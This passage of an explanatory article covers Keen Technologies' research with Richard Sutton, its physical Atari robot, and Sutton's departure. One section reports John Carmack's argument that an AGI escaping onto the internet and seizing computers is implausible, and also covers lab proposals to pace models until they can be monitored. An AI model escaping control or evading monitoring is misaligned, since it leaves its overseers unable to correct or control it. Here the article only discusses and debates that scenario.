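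Defenders of continual learning insist on the second meaning. They object that a language model trains once and its network doesn't change afterward. It can still keep notes during a task, which apparently raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast episode from Sequoia Capital, one of Keen's investors, Sutton said that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed, who founded Oak Lab with him, argue that the world is far more complex than any agent, so an agent's picture of it will always be approximate and need constant updating.

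Some of Sutton's other criticisms have not held up well. In July 2026 he told a conference that current models lack goals and rewards and can't discover knowledge on their own, according to 金 (2026), in *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验*. OpenAI's results in mathematics are hard to reconcile with his claim about discovery, and the labs do train their models with rewards, after the prediction training. Sutton also has no finished alternative. He conceded at the same conference that nobody can yet build the architecture he proposes and that AGI might take 5, 10 or even 20 years, according to 胡 (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*.

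*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) also gives direct evidence on how much a few clever ideas contribute. Patel and Han trained small models with every combination of public recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training methods made it only 3.7 times as efficient. The runs were tiny by industry standards and the tests fairly easy, so the ratio may differ for the largest models. But collecting and filtering data is laborious work that can't be reduced to a few ideas on the back of an envelope, and a large staff helps with it.

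This evidence weakens the claim that buying computing power should wait, since the labs bought it early and got systems that now do original research. The claim that one person could find what is left has held up somewhat better, because continual learning could still depend on a short, overlooked idea. But many more people are now looking for that idea, with far better equipment.

### Safety work and the data-center delay

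Carmack told Fridman in August 2022 that AI safety work was "premature" and that he wouldn't put any of his money into it. He thought people should start talking seriously about safety once they had a system at the level of a slow-learning toddler, and probably not before.

Carmack's reason was that he didn't believe in a fast takeoff, a sudden leap from the first AGI to one that takes over the world. He expected the first AGI to need thousands of GPUs in specialized data centers, which take years to build. He had heard of one where the builders wired the network wrong and spent a month redoing it. He called the idea that an AGI would escape onto the internet and instantly seize other computers "clearly nonsense", because no amount of intelligence lets a program open network connections above a certain rate. He also argued that software tuned for one arrangement of chips wouldn't run well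 on another, and that an AGI spread over a million phones might think at a thousandth of the speed. He therefore expected people to have time to debate the dangers once they knew what they were debating.

Carmack granted that some people had a principled case for starting early, because they expected AI to move too fast for society's slow ways of reaching agreement. "And maybe that's true," he said.

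Data centers still take years to build. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, Nesov doesn't expect companies to finish most of the buildout of a chip system announced for 2027 until 2029. The programmer George Hotz defends a view much like Carmack's in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (2026), a post on his blog, "the singularity is nearer". He writes that making a chip takes three months and a boat from China takes three weeks, however intelligent the AI is.

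But Carmack's argument also requires that most data centers be built after the first signs of AGI, and the labs didn't wait for those signs to start building. A company that discovers a much better algorithm today can run it in existing data centers. It is still unclear whether AI can keep speeding up AI research on a fixed amount of hardware. Davidson estimates that AI labor has already roughly doubled the speed of research without running short of computing power. He still thinks a shortage could slow research later, and calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

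The labs have been about as slow to agree as the people Carmack disagreed with feared. In November 2026 Pachocki proposed that the labs adopt common limits based on log-perplexity and other measurements, and cross a limit only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan replied for Anthropic in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published his company's own curve and welcomed shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using log-perplexity as a limit. The labs were still discussing what to measure after OpenAI's models had begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

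## What Keen did with its independence, 2023 to 2026

Keen Technologies began 2023 with three people and no office. Carmack had hired Gloria Kennickell, an engineer from the Dallas area, and his brother Peter, who worked from Kansas City as chief financial officer. Dallas Innovates reported that one or two more hires were expected that year. Carmack worked upstairs in his house in Highland Park, Texas. He used a desktop PC mostly for debugging and ran bigger tests on a larger machine or in the cloud.

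Keen grew slowly. *AI pioneer Sutton partners with ex-Meta executive to counter industry ‘groupthink’* (Snyder, 2023) described it as a five-person company in September 2023. In 2025 John Carmack listed six researchers: himself, Kennickell, Richard Sutton, Joseph Modayil, Khurram Javed and Lucas Nestler. Peter Carmack would bring the total to seven if he was still there.

### The partnership with Richard Sutton

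Carmack and Sutton announced their partnership in Edmonton, Canada, on September 25, 2023. Sutton had recently left Google, which had closed the Edmonton office of its DeepMind lab. He was to lead research at Keen while keeping his posts at the University of Alberta and Amii and setting up a nonprofit research institute.

Sutton brought the theory. He developed temporal-difference learning, in which a program predicts how much reward it will collect from now on. A moment later, knowing slightly more, it predicts again and corrects the first prediction to match the reward it has just received plus the new prediction. This lets it learn while it acts, before the final outcome is known. Carmack, who had read Sutton's textbook twice while teaching himself AI, contributed the company, the money and three decades of experience making programs run fast.

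Carmack told Amii that both men were "somewhat outside the mainstream" in their focus on agency and time, which they thought the field was missing. They wanted a system that acts in the world and learns from the results for as long as it runs.

The partners aimed to have a toddler-level prototype that showed signs of life by 2030. "We don't even have line of sight," Carmack told Snyder. He had used the same phrase in 2019 to explain why the problem attracted him. Four years later he had reason to think the problems he had to solve didn't require "some inhuman level of insight", but he still couldn't list them, which makes his estimate of about six missing insights look even more like a guess.

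### From a video wall to Atari

Carmack gave his fullest account of Keen's research at Upper Bound 2025, Amii's annual conference in Edmonton. Amii posted a recording (*Keen Technologies Research Directions*, 2025), and Carmack's slides (Keen Technologies, *Research Directions*) and notes (Keen Technologies, *UpperBound 25 talk notes*) are also public. In the notes, which are the longest of the three, he is unusually frank about what went wrong.

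Carmack first planned an endless "video wall" of television and games. An agent would wander along it, led by its own curiosity, and learn by watching video that objects still exist when out of sight. He expected this to make games easier to learn. He eventually dropped the video because playing several games already raised plenty of fundamental problems.

Carmack also started at too low a level of software. He wrote code directly for the graphics chips, then moved up through a series of libraries to PyTorch, the standard tool that most researchers begin with. He spent too long on local machines before renting remote ones. He first chose games for the Sega Master System, partly to be contrarian, then decided it was more useful to compare his results with the large body of research on Atari games.

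That research began with DeepMind's 2013 program, which learned Atari games from the pixels on the screen. Such experiments usually allow 200 million frames, more than 38 days of continuous play at 60 frames a second. A person can learn many of these games in an hour or so. Newer programs need far less practice, but Carmack thinks they still don't retain skills as well as cats and dogs do. When a program learns one game, spends millions of steps on others and then returns, it plays the first game almost at random. It relearns the game faster than it first learned it, but he still considers the forgetting unacceptable.

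Agents forget earlier games because every update to a neural network changes its output for every input, at least slightly. Carmack pointed out that even if the changes from later games were only random noise, they would destroy the old skill after billions of steps. He proposed a test in which an agent cycles three times through perhaps eight games, with 400,000 frames in each cycle, and only the last cycle counts. Nobody tells the agent which game it is playing. To do well, it would have to learn quickly, remember, and use what it learned in one game to play another.

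### Reality is not turn-based

In a normal Atari experiment, the simulated game freezes until the program picks an action, then immediately shows the result. Carmack compared this to a board game, and real life to soccer, where play continues while the players think. Freezing the game hides two difficulties.

One problem is speed, because some of the newer programs are far too slow to play in real time. A program can take a second to choose a move without penalty if the game waits for it. The other problem is delay. Carmack encouraged researchers to make each action take effect a little late, which takes only a couple of lines of code. Most older algorithms got gradually worse as the delay grew, faster in Breakout than in Ms. Pac-Man. Many of the best modern ones failed because they predict what an action will do to the screen and assume it will happen immediately.

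A programmer can recover much of the lost performance by building the exact delay into the program. Carmack regards this as avoiding the problem, since people cope with delays that nobody has measured for them. In his slides, he also calls parallel environments "a crutch". Many agents learn from dozens of copies of a game at once, which gives them more varied experience, whereas an animal has only one life to learn from.

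### A robot with a joystick

Keen tested these ideas with a robot. In the 2025 version, a camera filmed a screen connected to an Atari 2600+, a modern console that runs old Atari games. A laptop chose the moves and learned as it played, and three small motors moved a physical joystick.

Reading the score was the hardest part. The agent needs the score because it learns from rewards, but in some games the score disappears or moves around, and lighting can make it hard to read from the camera image. Keen wrote several score readers and still worried that they would malfunction in front of the audience. The motors and joysticks wore out. While moving the joystick between positions, the robot could also trigger an action the agent hadn't chosen, which caused stray shots in Atlantis.

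*Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026), Keen's later paper, presents a sturdier design and the measurements. The team replaced the console with a small computer that runs the games and displays black-and-white tags beside the picture. The agent reads the tags to learn whether it has just gained or lost points. This made the robot reliable but avoided the problem of reading the score from the screen, as a human player does. The team also fitted metal gears, smoothed the joystick's movements and wrote a "reflex" that briefly releases a motor when it draws too much current. The parts for the robot cost about $400 and the whole system less than $1,000, presumably without the desktop computer that runs the agent. Keen had promised to release the work openly, and the paper links to the code and building instructions.

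To measure the delay, the team displayed a symbol for a particular move and timed how long the joystick took to make it. The delay averaged roughly 165 milliseconds, or about ten frames of the game, which is similar to human reaction times. That figure excludes any time a neural network would take to choose a move.

The agent then learned six games, including Pong and Ms. Pac-Man, for five and a half hours each. Its method was fairly conventional. It judged a move by adding the rewards over the next 12 frames, or 0.4 seconds, to its own estimate of all later rewards. Each update used 16 samples, four from the latest moments and the rest drawn at random from a replay buffer, a store of past experience.

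The team repeated each game four or five times, for about 145 hours of play in all, and nobody had to intervene. The agent improved at every game. It is harder to judge how its play compares with a human's, because the team measured average reward per step rather than final scores. In his 2025 slides, Carmack had said only that human-level play "looks feasible".

In the most interesting result, agents that had practiced for six hours played worse in all six games when moved to a second robot built to the same design. In Pong, the paddle went the right way but kept narrowly missing the ball. In two games the team let the agent keep learning on the new robot, and it improved. That supports Carmack and Sutton's case for lifelong learning, since no engineer can list every small difference between two machines in advance. The support is modest because most researchers would expect more practice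 on the new robot to help, and the agent was adapting to a slightly different joystick, not remembering one game while it learned another.

### The handicap Carmack chose

A robot was a strange choice for Carmack, who in 2022 had called working in the physical world a huge handicap on the way to AGI. A simulator could have run the experiment's 145 hours of play in parallel and much faster than real time, without wearing out any gears.

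In his notes and slides, Carmack doesn't mention the earlier remark or a change of mind. He calls the robot "kind of a stunt" and gives "contact with reality" as a reason for building it. He probably meant it as an occasional check on ideas developed in simulation, which would be compatible with his earlier remark. He also used the robot to tease people who think AGI in a robot body is close, suggesting they ask their dancing humanoid to pick up a joystick and learn an obscure video game.

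But the check did not strictly need a robot, since anyone can add a delay to a simulated game, as Carmack recommended. The robot was more useful for finding problems that nobody had thought to simulate, such as the stray shots and the small differences between two supposedly identical machines.

### Sutton and Javed leave

Sutton and Javed announced on July 13, 2026, that they were leaving Keen to found Oak Lab. They were two of the Atari paper's five authors, and Javed had designed the robot's joystick mechanism. They left before Javed and colleagues were due to present the paper at a conference in Montréal, a month after the announcement.

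Sutton praised Carmack and Keen in his announcement, according to The Next Web, and said that he and Javed wanted to follow "a slightly different path toward understanding intelligence". *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (Cole, 2026) quotes him saying that Oak Lab, like Keen, believes in reinforcement learning and in intelligence that comes from experience. He criticized deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes him calling current methods "weak and inefficient" and saying he wanted "a thorough reworking" before anyone built on them.

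Carmack had publicly described part of this disagreement a year earlier, in the Keen Technologies notes. He wrote that Sutton and Modayil liked agents that learn from each moment as it passes and store nothing. He doubted that such an agent could learn varied tasks over days of training, and suggested that it could store everything, since terabytes of storage are affordable. Oak Lab's algorithms learn without storing or replaying data.

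Sutton thinks a better algorithm can prevent forgetting. He told Sequoia Capital that each connection in a network should have its own learning speed, which the network also learns. Most connections would then barely change when the network learned something new, so it would keep its old knowledge. He would also keep adding new units with random settings, because a network loses its initial variety as it trains. Keen's Atari results can't settle the argument, because the agent had a replay buffer and learned each game separately.

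Sutton didn't say that the replay buffer split the company, and Carmack was not a firm defender of standard methods. In the same notes, Carmack wondered whether neural networks trained by backpropagation were the right base, and found it "scary" to consider leaving them. Sutton and Javed may have wanted to choose their own experiments, or to own more of the company that ran them.

Oak Lab's long-term target is an agent with a trillion adjustable settings that learns and plans on 20 watts. Javed acknowledged in an interview with Sequoia Capital that this is impossible with current memory chips, and he is counting on five to ten years of better hardware. The interviewers included Sonya Huang, the partner who handles Sequoia's investment in Keen, and Sutton said he had talked to them about investing that day. Sequoia has not announced an investment in Oak Lab. Oak Lab and Keen are both tiny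 companies, and they agree about nearly everything except how to train the network.

### Keen in late 2026

Keen has announced no second funding round, product or revenue, and has not said how much of its $20 million is left. When Snyder wrote in September 2023 that Carmack had announced the $20 million "in August", he meant the August 2022 round. If Keen spent $2 million a year, the money would last a decade, and Keen would have spent about $8 million by August 2026. At $4 million a year, it would have spent $16 million by then and would soon need more. Six researchers could easily cost more than $2 million a year, though some were probably part-time and Carmack could cover a shortfall himself.

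If nobody else has joined or left, four of the six researchers remain: Carmack, Kennickell, Modayil and Nestler. Modayil also has a post at the Openmind Research Institute, which appears to be the nonprofit Sutton was setting up in 2023. Carmack has not publicly explained how the departures change Keen's plans, and the 2025 talk is still his most recent detailed account of the company's direction.

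Keen has closely followed the practical plans Carmack described to his investors. It stayed small, sold nothing and worked on basic problems with cheap hardware. He had also warned them that the investment would probably fail, so slow progress is consistent with what he told them.

Keen has drifted further from Carmack's idea of being a random test point. He wanted to search far from where academics were looking, but he then hired Sutton, the founder of reinforcement learning, and one of Sutton's former students, and settled on Atari, the field's most familiar set of games. Both choices were reasonable, since Sutton knew more about learning from experience than almost anyone and Atari made Keen's results comparable with other people's. Still, by 2025 Keen was more a small branch of the Alberta school of reinforcement learning than an outsider. Sutton, who founded that school, is no longer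 at Keen.

The 2030 prototype also looks distant. Keen's published agent learns one old game at a time, and in 2025 Carmack still considered remembering several games an open problem. He did say he would be worried if a language model could carefully learn to perform well in an environment it had never seen, even very inefficiently. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 come close to that, although the games in that test advance only when the player moves.
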